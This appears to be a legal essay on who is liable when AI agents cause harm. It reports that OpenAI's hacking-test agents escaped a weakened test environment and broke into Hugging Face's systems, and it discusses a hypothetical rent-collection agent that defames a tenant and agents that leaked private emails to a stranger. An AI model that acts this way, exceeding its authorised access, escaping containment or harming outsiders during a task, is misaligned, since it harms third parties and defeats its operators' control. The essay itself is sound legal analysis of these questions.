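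But recklessness is the test for only half of the offence. The defendant must *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation and, as a result, *recklessly* cause damage, for example by breaking into a network on purpose and then carelessly crashing it. Lowering the safeguards may show that OpenAI was reckless about what its agents would do, but not that it intended them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The fourth offence requires no mental element for the damage, but it still requires intentional access.

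A prosecutor would also have to prove damage, which the statute defines as impairing the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying a file may not be enough, but the agents altered a private code repository and created new processes in Hugging Face's infrastructure, so damage is probably easier to prove than intention.

### Morris's worm and Porsche's update

Cohen and colleagues rely on two precedents in which software did more harm than its owner wanted, but neither really covers a case in which no human intended the crime.

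The defendant in *United States v. Morris* (1991), Robert Morris, was a Cornell graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the early internet to show how weak its security was. He wanted it to spread quietly, but it copied itself much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause harm as well as to access the computers. The appeals court held that intent to access them was enough and upheld his conviction.

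The case does help a prosecutor in one way, because the court treated the access as Morris's even though he didn't choose the individual machines or direct the program after its release. That defeats any argument that a company cannot access a computer through software that picks its own targets. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI built an environment that was supposed to prevent its agents from doing so. The environment was badly built, but a failed attempt to contain the agents is poor evidence that OpenAI intended them to get out.

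The statute's history supports the same conclusion. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the access offences to target people who clearly meant to get into someone else's files. The court in *Morris* discussed this change at some length.

In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case, a car owner complained that a software update Porsche sent remotely had damaged the car's system. A federal court in Georgia allowed the claim to go ahead, holding that the owner had adequately alleged the necessary intent. The court ruled only on the pleadings, and Porsche had certainly meant to send the update to its customers' cars.

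A more recent civil case has the same feature. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser Comet shopped in the password-protected accounts of Amazon customers who had given it their login details. According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), the judge granted a preliminary injunction mainly because the access had allegedly continued after Amazon expressly told Perplexity to stop. The injunction is on hold pending appeal. Alston & Bird take the decision as a sign that courts will apply existing law to AI agents instead of treating them as something the law doesn't cover. That seems right, but the decision may not extend to cases where no human intended the access, because Perplexity wanted its browser to be in those accounts.

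### Can knowledge replace intention?

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current statute to bring charges over hacks like this one. The department's policy supports him, because it requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI apparently didn't know that the agents were inside Hugging Face at the time.

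Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagrees about future cases. He thinks only the first company to suffer such an incident can plausibly say it didn't know what its agents might do. After the second, third or fourth incident, he says, another hack is "at a minimum knowing".

This moves too quickly from knowing that something can happen to knowing that it will. A lorry company knows that its drivers sometimes hit pedestrians, but that doesn't make the next accident deliberate. Kajunju's argument would be stronger if a company had run the same test thousands of times, and agents had broken out and hacked a stranger in one run out of every few hundred. If the company then started another thousand runs without changing anything, it could be practically certain that its agents would hack some stranger's computer, even though it couldn't say whose. *Morris* suggests that not knowing the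 particular machine is no defence. Courts sometimes treat a virtually certain result as an intended one, and a jury might be easily persuaded to do so. OpenAI was not in that position on 7 July, when it had just tightened the restrictions and may have believed that they would work.

OpenAI has since disclosed that its agents got into an Australian government health website, which Mills places around September, and that they interacted with American government systems in unusual ways. These incidents are better evidence of what OpenAI knew if they happened after July than if OpenAI only found out about them after July.

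Prosecutors might also argue wilful blindness. Alston & Bird cite *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that a defendant can count as knowing a fact if he believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. A laboratory that turned off its monitoring to avoid finding out would be at risk, but probably not one that had monitoring and responded poorly to the alerts, as OpenAI did in June.

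Alston & Bird think that someone who gives an agent only a vague instruction may be guilty if the hacking was foreseeable enough. Where nobody intended or anticipated the hacking, a conviction is unlikely unless the operator ignored warnings or switched off safety controls. OpenAI's own timeline includes a switched-off control and several warnings. But foreseeability is a negligence concept, and a judge is unlikely to convict someone of *intentional* access because he should have foreseen it.

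President Trump's Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June, doesn't change this, because an executive order cannot remove an element that Congress put in the offence. The order directs the attorney general to give priority to cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization".

### The same gap in England

An English prosecutor would face much the same problem under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The basic offence, in section 1, requires that the defendant intend to access a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya conclude that OpenAI does not seem to have had the required intention, and that the Act may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a system capable of hacking.

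Section 3 of the Act does cover a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and is reckless about whether it will impair the computer's operation, but he must know that the act is unauthorised. Parliament, like Congress, relaxed the mental element for the consequences of hacking but not for the hacking itself. People rarely broke into computers by accident in 1990, so this made sense at the time.

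### What Hugging Face would have to prove in a civil claim

Section 1030(g) of the hacking statute also lets a person who suffers damage or loss because of a violation sue for compensation, usually after showing losses of at least $5,000 within a year. "Loss" includes the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems, which is probably most of what Hugging Face spent. Cohen and colleagues suggest that victims could sue under this section on a theory of recklessness or foreseeability.

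A civil claim still requires a violation, so the lack of intent defeats it too. The section also bars claims for the negligent design of software, which may rule out a suit by a victim whose main complaint is that OpenAI built its test environment carelessly.

Negligence is a more natural claim because it doesn't require intent. Hugging Face would need to prove only a duty of care, a breach and a resulting loss of a kind that negligence law compensates.

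Hugging Face has a good deal of evidence that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI ran a hacking test with the safeguards off, decided on 27 June not to stop it, and restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. It then didn't notice that anything was wrong until 19 July. OpenAI would answer that it had isolated the agents and fixed the problems it knew about, and that its precautions failed because of a flaw nobody had yet discovered. It could add that laboratories need such tests to make models safe. These are serious points, but OpenAI was testing whether models could find unknown flaws, so the test's safety should not have depended on their failing to find one.

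After the attack, OpenAI stopped the test, cut off outbound connections and isolated its research workloads more strongly. An American court would not normally let Hugging Face use these changes to prove negligence, since that would discourage companies from making them. The court could admit them as evidence if OpenAI claimed that they had been impractical before the attack.

Causation is easier to prove here than in the Law Commission's household robot example, where nobody can explain what went wrong. OpenAI has published a day-by-day reconstruction. It also concluded that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe, which is close to an admission that leaving them on would have made a difference. OpenAI could still try to reduce the damages by pointing to weaknesses in Hugging Face's security.

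The type of loss may be the biggest problem. American and English courts readily compensate injuries and property damage. They are much more reluctant to compensate a stranger who has lost only money, partly because one careless act can cost a great many people a little money each. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court rejected claims by local businesses that had lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents from their homes. The leak had clearly hurt the businesses, but it hadn't damaged their property.

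Hugging Face could argue that compromised servers and altered code are damaged property, though courts disagree about when harm to data counts as property damage. It could also argue that the reason for the rule doesn't apply, because it was the direct target of the attack and not one of thousands of neighbouring businesses. I expect the second argument would appeal more to a judge, but either could fail. Negligence law doesn't require intent, then, but it may not cover Hugging Face's losses. The hacking statute does cover them, but it requires intent, and no human intended the attack.

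Hugging Face may also have a claim for breach of contract. OpenAI was its customer, and a customer that breaks a contract is usually liable even if it did not mean to. Whether the actions of OpenAI's agents breached the contract would depend on its terms.

A lawsuit may not be worth the trouble anyway. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. He would have had trouble getting a jury to award what he requested from OpenAI a few days later, which ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports was $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and full details of the attack.

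### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to amend the hacking statute. It would create separate criminal and civil liability for the operator who runs an AI agent and for the developer who builds it.

According to Mills's summary, the bill would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. It would make a developer liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. Neither test requires anyone to have intended the access.

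OpenAI was both operator and developer in July. As a developer, it would have trouble denying that it knew its models could hack, since it was testing how well they could do it. The case would then depend entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable. The same would be true of almost any leading AI company, because all of them know that their models can hack. The developer test is therefore very close to ordinary negligence.

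The operator test is less clear. Legal recklessness requires awareness of risk, which the law does not attribute to software, so presumably the operator must be the reckless one. Under Mills's wording, the operator need only know that he is running the agent. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), instead describes an operator who knows that the agent will recklessly cause damage. Mills's version would probably cover OpenAI's conduct in July if a jury thought it reckless to restart the tests. The version in the news report would not, since nobody knew that the agents would attack Hugging Face, and it would leave the gap almost as wide as before.

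Hawley's description supports the broader reading. At a Senate hearing the day before, he spoke of products that companies make "in a reckless kind of way". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

On that reading, the bill would create a separate offence of running or building a dangerous agent without enough care, just as German law has a separate offence of inducing false testimony. It could also solve Hugging Face's civil problem, because a victim would not have to prove an intentional break-in to recover the response costs that the statute already counts as loss.

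The developer test seems well suited to compensation but less so to prison. Criminal law sometimes punishes negligence, usually when someone has died. Under this bill, an engineer could apparently commit a federal crime by misjudging which safeguards are reasonable, in a field with no agreed standard. 葉 reports that Murphy nevertheless wants executives to face possible jail time. It would be better to require recklessness for the criminal offence and leave negligence to the civil courts.

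### Ohm's testimony and the case for existing law

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI would make the report read like a criminal indictment that included the defendant's confession.

Comparing the models to an employee shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the intent that is missing here. An employee who spent four days breaking into another company would have intended to do it, and prosecutors could charge him and then ask whether his intention counted as the company's. Ohm acknowledged this problem, telling the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the hacking laws in some cases.

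His proposals mostly concern civil liability. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he suggested that Congress let people sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute when an AI agent commits a cyberattack, and recommended strict liability where an attack causes death or serious physical injury. Hugging Face could have used the first proposal but not the second, since nobody was hurt.

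Ohm also thinks existing law can help considerably. State tort law is flexible, and the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The Commission doesn't need to prove that anyone intended a crime, although it would have to treat poor containment of AI agents as an unfair practice. California has also passed a law that stops defendants in civil cases from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously, but claimants still have to prove carelessness and a kind of loss the law compensates.

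Most Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China than about gaps in the hacking laws. The day before, the White House had announced safety commitments by AI executives. President Trump called them "morally binding", but a moral commitment would not have covered any of Hugging Face's costs.

Bailey has a more lawyerly objection to amending the statute. He told Johnson that computer crime laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies, and that it isn't clear a special rule for AI agents would help. Congress could meet this objection by making it an offence to run *any* program while recklessly ignoring a serious risk that it will break into other people's computers. That would cover an AI laboratory that restarts a test too soon, and also a graduate student who loses control of a worm he meant to keep on his own machines.

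## Whether software can be treated like an employee: the English legal statement of 2026

Paul Ohm's comparison between OpenAI's agents and an OpenAI employee is more useful in a civil claim than in a criminal one. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face while doing his job, Hugging Face would not have to show that his managers wanted him to do it or supervised him badly. It could probably hold OpenAI liable simply as his employer. Companies now give software a lot of work that employees used to do, but in July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law does not extend this rule of employer liability to software.

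### What makes an employer pay

To establish vicarious liability, a claimant must show that the wrongdoer was an employee or very like one, that he committed a tort, and that the tort was closely connected with his work.

Vicarious liability does not require formal employment. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), a prisoner working in a prison kitchen dropped a sack of rice on the catering manager. The UK Supreme Court held the ministry liable because the prisoner was doing the prison's work under its direction. Vicarious liability does not usually extend to independent contractors. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the court held that the bank was not liable for a doctor's alleged sexual assaults during medical examinations it had arranged, because the doctor was in business for himself.

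The close connection requirement causes the most trouble, particularly when an employee does something his employer would never have allowed. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, discusses the American case *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), in which a drunk Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on a drydock wall for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The government had to pay because drunk sailors crossing the dock to return to their ship were a normal risk of running a ship. The government would not have been liable if he had damaged something in the street on his way back.

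In the English case of *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), by contrast, the Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not liable when one of its auditors published the payroll details of almost 100,000 colleagues. He had the data only because his job was to send it to the company's outside auditors, but the court held that he was pursuing a personal vendetta against the supermarket.

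Lawyers usually give four reasons for making a blameless employer pay. The employer controls the work, so the threat of liability encourages it to choose and supervise its staff carefully. It benefits from the work. It created the risk by putting this person in this job. Finally, it can usually afford to pay, because it can insure itself and pass the cost on to customers, while the employee may be unable to pay the damages.

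### The Taskforce's reasoning

The Taskforce is an industry-led group with government support, and its chairman, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is one of the most senior judges in England. Two other judges are members, according to 5RB's *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published* (2026). Six barristers drafted the statement, and the Taskforce consulted on a draft before publishing the final version on 7 July. The statement does not bind any court. But as Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) notes, English courts have cited and followed the Taskforce's earlier work on cryptocurrency, so a judge with no precedent on AI will probably take this statement seriously.

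*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) summarises the argument that deployers are not vicariously liable for their software because software cannot commit a tort.

Huberman noticed an odd result of this some years before the Taskforce wrote. Suppose a delivery company replaces its drivers with robots. If a human driver looks away for a second and hits a cyclist, the company pays, even if he was the best driver it could find. If a similar error causes a robot to hit the cyclist, and the company chose and maintained the robot with reasonable care, the company may owe the cyclist nothing in negligence. All four reasons for making an employer pay still apply, although the company now exercises control through settings and updates instead of supervision. The company could even save money by switching to robots that crashed slightly more often than its drivers.

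On causation, the Taskforce compared an AI system with a child. As Mandagere explains, a child's act does not usually break the chain of causation between a careless adult and the harm, even if the child acted deliberately. Just as Catherine Michael could not blame the five-year-old who gave the poison, a company that carelessly releases an AI system cannot escape liability on the ground that the system acted autonomously. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely a court is to hold its developer liable for what it does autonomously.

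The comparison with children also shows how much the Taskforce's position differs from vicarious liability. English parents are not automatically liable for their children's torts, but they are liable if they were careless themselves, for example by leaving a loaded air rifle within reach. A company using AI is in roughly the same position. It can't use the system's autonomy as an excuse, but the victim still has to prove that some human or company was at fault.

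Even then, the developer of a general-purpose model may be hard to hold liable. Whittaker (2026), in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports that such a developer is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not have foreseen, but that the maker of a narrowly targeted application is more likely to be. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that advised the drafters.

The statement covers only private law and only harm that nobody set out to cause. It therefore covers cases like the Hugging Face attack, but not one where a user tells an agent to blackmail his former partner. Whittaker lists other exclusions, including data protection, intellectual property and the economic torts, which deal with deliberate interference in someone's business. English criminal law rarely makes employers vicariously liable, and it has different rules for deciding when an employee's intention counts as the company's.

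### Duties that a hospital cannot hand over

The final statement added the non-delegable duty as a route to liability that does not require an employee. Mills & Reeve describe this as one of the statement's most important additions.

The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an independent contractor. The council did not employ the swimming teacher or the lifeguard, so it could not be vicariously liable for them. The Supreme Court held that the council could still be liable for any carelessness on their part, because the school had taken responsibility for the pupil and had delegated part of it to the contractor.

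The Taskforce applied this idea to a hospital trust in the National Health Service that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care it undertook to provide. A patient may find it much easier to sue the trust than a software company abroad. The trust can then ask the developer to contribute to the damages (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, 2026). Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises hospitals to negotiate robust indemnities from their suppliers.

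Employers also have a non-delegable duty to provide a safe system of work. A warehouse worker injured by a robot may therefore have a good claim against his employer even when a visitor injured by the same robot does not. If an employee is hurt by defective equipment and the defect was the manufacturer's fault, a 1969 statute goes further and treats the defect as the employer's negligence too.

The position is less clear if nobody was at fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says that the holder of a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. But in *Woodland* the duty was to make sure that someone took reasonable care, and the council was liable only if the people running the lesson had not taken it. The Taskforce's hospital example likewise assumes that the developer was to blame. Suppose instead that the developer tested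 the tool thoroughly, the trust chose it sensibly, and the radiologist had good reason to trust it, but the tool missed a tumour that any competent radiologist would have seen. Clyde & Co accept that a claim based on the clinician's negligence would fail in a case like this.

The patient's best argument would be that the trust promised a competent diagnosis, and that what the tool did would have been negligent if a radiologist had done it. A court that accepted this would be judging the software as if it were a human professional, which is a much bigger step than holding a hospital liable for its supplier's carelessness.

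Most people harmed by AI systems are not patients, pupils or employees. Hugging Face was not in OpenAI's care, and a cyclist hit by a company's robot is not in that company's care.

### Whose tort is it?

The Taskforce's argument assumes that the employer is liable for the *employee's* tort. English judges did not always accept this. On an older theory, the law treats the employee's act as the employer's own, and the employer is liable if that act broke a duty the employer owed.

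In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a husband and wife worked for the same employer, and the husband's carelessness at work injured the wife. At the time, spouses could not sue each other in tort. The employer argued that since the husband wasn't liable, it could not be liable for him. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held the employer liable. Lord Denning reasoned that the employer was liable for its own failure, committed through the husband.

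On that theory, it matters much less that software is not a person. If a delivery robot drives onto the pavement, the law would treat the company as having driven there, and a court would ask whether a reasonable driver would have done so. The robot wouldn't need to owe anybody a duty. This is close to the attribution theory of innocent agency, under which the child's act counted as Michael's.

The House of Lords rejected Denning's theory in *Staveley Iron & Chemical Co v Jones* (1956), a case about a crane driver. The judges said that if the driver had not been negligent, his employer had committed no tort either. *Broom v Morgan* survives on the narrower ground that the husband did commit a tort and his wife was merely barred from suing him for it. Software differs from the husband because it owes no duty.

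The Taskforce is right about current English law. But the House of Lords chose between these theories seventy years ago, in a dispute about human workers, when nobody was thinking about workers who could not owe a duty. The Supreme Court could reconsider, and some academics still prefer the older view. Huberman cites Robert Stevens, who argues that vicarious liability attributes the employee's *act* to the employer, not just liability for it.

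American law keeps a version of the older theory for authorised acts. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), an influential summary of American case law, a principal can be liable for an agent's authorised conduct if the same conduct by the principal would have been a tort. For example, if an estate agent innocently repeats the seller's lie about the roof, the seller has committed fraud but the agent has not.

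The same Restatement rules out this route for software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) quotes its definition of agency, which requires one person to agree to act for another and under the other's control. Under a comment elsewhere in the Restatement, computer programs can be neither principals nor agents, and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions unexpectedly, the user's legal position is the same as if any other tool had malfunctioned. The drafters, writing sixteen years before ChatGPT, limited this to the position "at present".

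### Proposals to extend the rule

Huberman proposes a new legal category for autonomous machines, which he calls "pure legal agents". These machines could make their deployers liable, as employees can make their employers liable, but would have no rights or duties of their own. He adapts each of the three requirements of vicarious liability.

Instead of looking for an employee's tort, a court would ask whether a reasonable person would have behaved as the machine outwardly did. If a self-driving car runs a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, the court can apply this test without inspecting the code. Huberman borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the easiest way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume it knows the rules and wants to win. A court could take the same approach without deciding whether the machine really wants anything.

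Huberman would replace the employment requirement with a requirement that someone deployed the machine for their own purposes. He would replace the close connection test with the question of whether the harm was a characteristic risk of that deployment. Harm from a driving error would qualify. He thinks carbon monoxide poisoning might not qualify if a car programmed to experiment with saving energy caused it by starting its engine in a closed garage. This seems too generous to the deployer, since strange experiments are a characteristic risk of telling a car to experiment.

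Huberman was writing about physical machines such as cars and surgical robots, but his test also fits the Hugging Face attack well. A person who used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers would commit a tort. OpenAI had given its agents hacking tasks, and attacking the wrong target is a characteristic risk of hacking tests, just as drunk sailors are a characteristic risk of running a ship. Under his test, OpenAI would have to pay even if it had isolated the agents as carefully as anyone could.

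His standard does not cover abilities that people lack. A reasonable person cannot see in the dark or react in a hundredth of a second, so a robot would meet the standard even if it could easily have avoided an accident that no human could have. This matters more as machines become better than people at the tasks they are given.

Some torts also require intention or knowledge, and outward behaviour may not show whether either is present. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, worry that if liability depends on intent, companies could escape it by using AI. They propose objective standards. The law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does, or it could ignore intention and require reasonable care or impose strict liability. In either case, the people and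 companies that design, deploy and use the program would be liable.

Ayres and Balkin give defamation as an example. American law requires public figures who sue to prove that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, so that fear of being sued does not keep people out of public debate. A chatbot has no such fear, so they see little reason to give it the same protection. They would treat a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone more like a badly designed product than a careless journalist.

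This is a good answer to the problem of intent, but it is only partly a theory of vicarious liability. Much of what Ayres and Balkin propose is a duty on companies to reduce risk, and a company that had taken every reasonable step might owe nothing. Under Huberman's theory, that company would still be liable for what the machine did, just as a careful employer is liable for an employee's careless driving.

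In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan also proposes keeping negligence but extending it to more kinds of loss. Courts would recognise a duty of care when a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. This would help Hugging Face with its biggest difficulty, courts' reluctance to compensate purely financial loss, but it would still have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

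### An employee without loyalty or fear

Legal agents owe their principals duties that ordinary tools do not. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, argue that AI agents fail at four of them:

- **Loyalty** requires acting only in the principal's interest. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
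- **Disclosure** requires telling the principal what he would want to know, but AI agents can't reliably examine and report their own reasoning.
- **Care** requires the competence of a normal professional, and there is no settled professional standard for AI agents.
- **Obedience** requires following lawful instructions and refusing unlawful ones. AI agents often do neither.

The failures of loyalty are a problem for Huberman's argument that machines don't need a duty of loyalty because they have no interests of their own and so work only for their deployers. A machine without interests can still serve someone other than its deployer. In another experiment that Cheong and colleagues describe, AI agents handed over 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other private information because a stranger had said the request was urgent.

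These failures are a good reason not to trust an AI agent as one would trust a solicitor, but a weaker reason to excuse the deployer when the agent injures an outsider. In *Lloyd v Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitor's clerk tricked a widow into signing her property over to him, and the firm had to compensate her even though he had been disloyal to it. An agent owes loyalty to its principal, so disloyalty is little reason to deny compensation to an outsider, such as a cyclist hit by a delivery robot.

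Cheong and colleagues also point out that liability cannot deter an AI agent, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. But vicarious liability works mainly by changing what the employer does, and the threat of paying damages isn't the main deterrent for human employees either. An English employer can in theory recover the damages it pays from the employee who caused the harm. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver reversed into his own father, and the employer's insurers successfully claimed the money back from the driver. The decision was so unpopular that insurers agreed not to bring such claims in ordinary cases.

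Kolt questions whether a deployer can supervise AI agents the way an employer supervises employees. People normally manage unreliable agents by rewarding good work, monitoring them and enforcing rules against them. Kolt argues that these methods may not work for AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale nobody can watch. If so, making the deployer liable won't improve supervision much. It could still encourage deployers to give their agents fewer permissions or less dangerous jobs, and it would still compensate victims.

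Scale is the harder problem, because a careless driver can injure only a limited number of people, while a flaw in a model may appear in thousands of businesses at once. Small businesses could face claims they can't pay, over a flaw that only the developer can fix. This raises the question of whether the deployer should be treated as the employer.

### Who would the employer be?

Suppose a developer trains a model by rewarding it for finishing tasks, which makes it very persistent. A software company builds a rent-collection service on the model, gives it access to email, and instructs it to keep escalating until a tenant replies. A landlord with one flat tells the service to get the overdue rent by Friday. On Thursday night the AI agent emails the tenant's boss, falsely claiming that the tenant is under investigation for fraud, and the tenant loses his job.

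If a human rent collector had sent that email in the course of his work, his employer would have to pay for the defamation. Here, there are three parties who might have to pay.

The landlord set the task and would have received the rent. But he could not see the software company's instructions and did not know that the service might contact anyone's boss. He may also be unable to pay damages. The software company chose the instructions and the email access, and could easily have blocked messages to anyone except the tenant. The developer made the model persistent and is the only one who can retrain it, but may never have heard of the rent-collection service. All three make money from the arrangement.

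The old cases on borrowed workers help somewhat. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver, who carelessly injured someone. The hirer had told the driver what to lift, but not how to work the crane. The House of Lords held that the harbour authority was still the driver's employer. The landlord resembles the hirer, since he said what he wanted and left the method to others.

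Choosing between the software company and the developer is harder because both shaped the method, but a court might not have to choose. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate crawled through ducting and broke a sprinkler, which flooded a factory. Two supervisors from different companies were on site, and either could have stopped him. The Court of Appeal held both companies vicariously liable and divided the damages equally.

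*AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for a group that includes the developer of an AI agent. Lee describes their influence over the agent as persistent and extensive but also hidden and incomplete, and would adapt agency law to deal with them instead of abandoning it. *Viasystems* suggests that tort law can at least accommodate two masters. But both supervisors in that case were watching the same man do the same job, whereas the developer's influence on the rent-collection model came months earlier and also affected millions of other conversations.

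The defendants would also argue that the agent was on what lawyers call a frolic of its own, like the auditor at Morrisons. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes this comparison seriously and proposes using the interaction log to find the point at which an agent left its authorised task. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs.

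The log would be valuable evidence, but the comparison with a frolic is misleading. The auditor was pursuing a grudge unrelated to his employer's business. The Davos agent was working, though very poorly, to get its user into Davos, and the rent-collection agent was working to collect rent. Employers have always been liable for work done badly, even in ways they had forbidden.

The software company looks like the best choice in the rent case because it decided what the agent could do to strangers and could have prevented this harm at the lowest cost. It would have a right to recover some of the money from the developer if the model itself was badly made. But this is a policy judgment that employment law doesn't require. Huberman declines to say whether users or distributors should count as deployers. Until a court or legislature decides, the tenant could spend years arguing about which company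 counts as the software's employer.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American judge has avoided that argument by treating the software company itself as the agent. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's system and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

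Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer and only supplied software. But the federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was an agent of its customers, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. A company that sold them a spreadsheet would not be their agent, even if they used it to sort applicants. Lin also saw no reason to treat decisions differently because software made them, since doing so would let employers avoid much of discrimination law by automating their hiring.

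Workday is a company, so it can be a legal agent, and it used the software to do its customers' work. Nobody therefore had to ask whether the software was a person or could owe a duty. In the rent case, a court could similarly treat the software company as the landlord's agent and the AI agent as the company's tool.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged forty or over could join. Workday had told the court that its customers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period. In July 2025 she extended the group to people screened by HiredScore, an AI hiring product that Workday had bought the year before. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminated.

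Mobley's surviving claims do not require proof of intent, an advantage that many other victims of AI lack. They allege disparate impact, a form of discrimination in which a hiring practice unjustifiably disadvantages a protected group. In the 2024 ruling, Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not adequately alleged that Workday meant to discriminate. Treating a vendor as an agent allows a plaintiff to sue it, but does not establish the intent that such claims require.

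## Whose knowledge counts as the company's: Quoine v B2C2 and Florida's case against OpenAI

Proving what a company intended is hard even when no AI is involved, because a company has no mind of its own. Courts therefore use rules of corporate attribution to decide whose acts and knowledge count as the company's. In *Quoine v B2C2*, judges in Singapore had to work out what a company knew about contracts that its software had made overnight without human involvement.

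### Ten bitcoins for one ether

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did almost all the routine buying and selling that kept its market going. In April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the exchange's software then treated two customers who were trading with borrowed ether as unable to repay it. The software automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, about ten bitcoins each, when the market price was about 0.04.

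The seller was B2C2, a trading firm that also used software. In thirteen trades it sold 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoins, roughly 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine's main defence was mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other side knew. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side behaved unconscionably and ought to have known of the mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning.

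The trial judge in the Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared B2C2's trading software to a kitchen blender. A court would ask the cook who filled the blender and switched it on what it was meant to do. For trading software, the judge said, the court should look at what the programmer knew when writing the relevant part. B2C2's programmer was Maxime Boonen, one of its directors. He had set a fallback price of ten bitcoins so that the program would have a number to use if the exchange's list of orders was empty. The judge found that Boonen mainly wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events and had not set out to exploit other people's mistakes.

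The Court of Appeal agreed by four to one, but it extended the relevant period up to the moment of the contract and included the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise a trader could discover that his software was profiting from a mistake, leave it on and plead ignorance. Boonen did not have to foresee this particular mistake, since programmers cannot predict the future. It would have been enough if he had known that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept his price and had meant to take advantage, but he had not. On the morning after the trades he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown", but what he had realised by then did not matter because the contracts had already been made.

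The majority also thought the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. That alone was probably enough to defeat the main version of Quoine's defence, so the discussion of Boonen's knowledge is a slightly weaker precedent than it looks.

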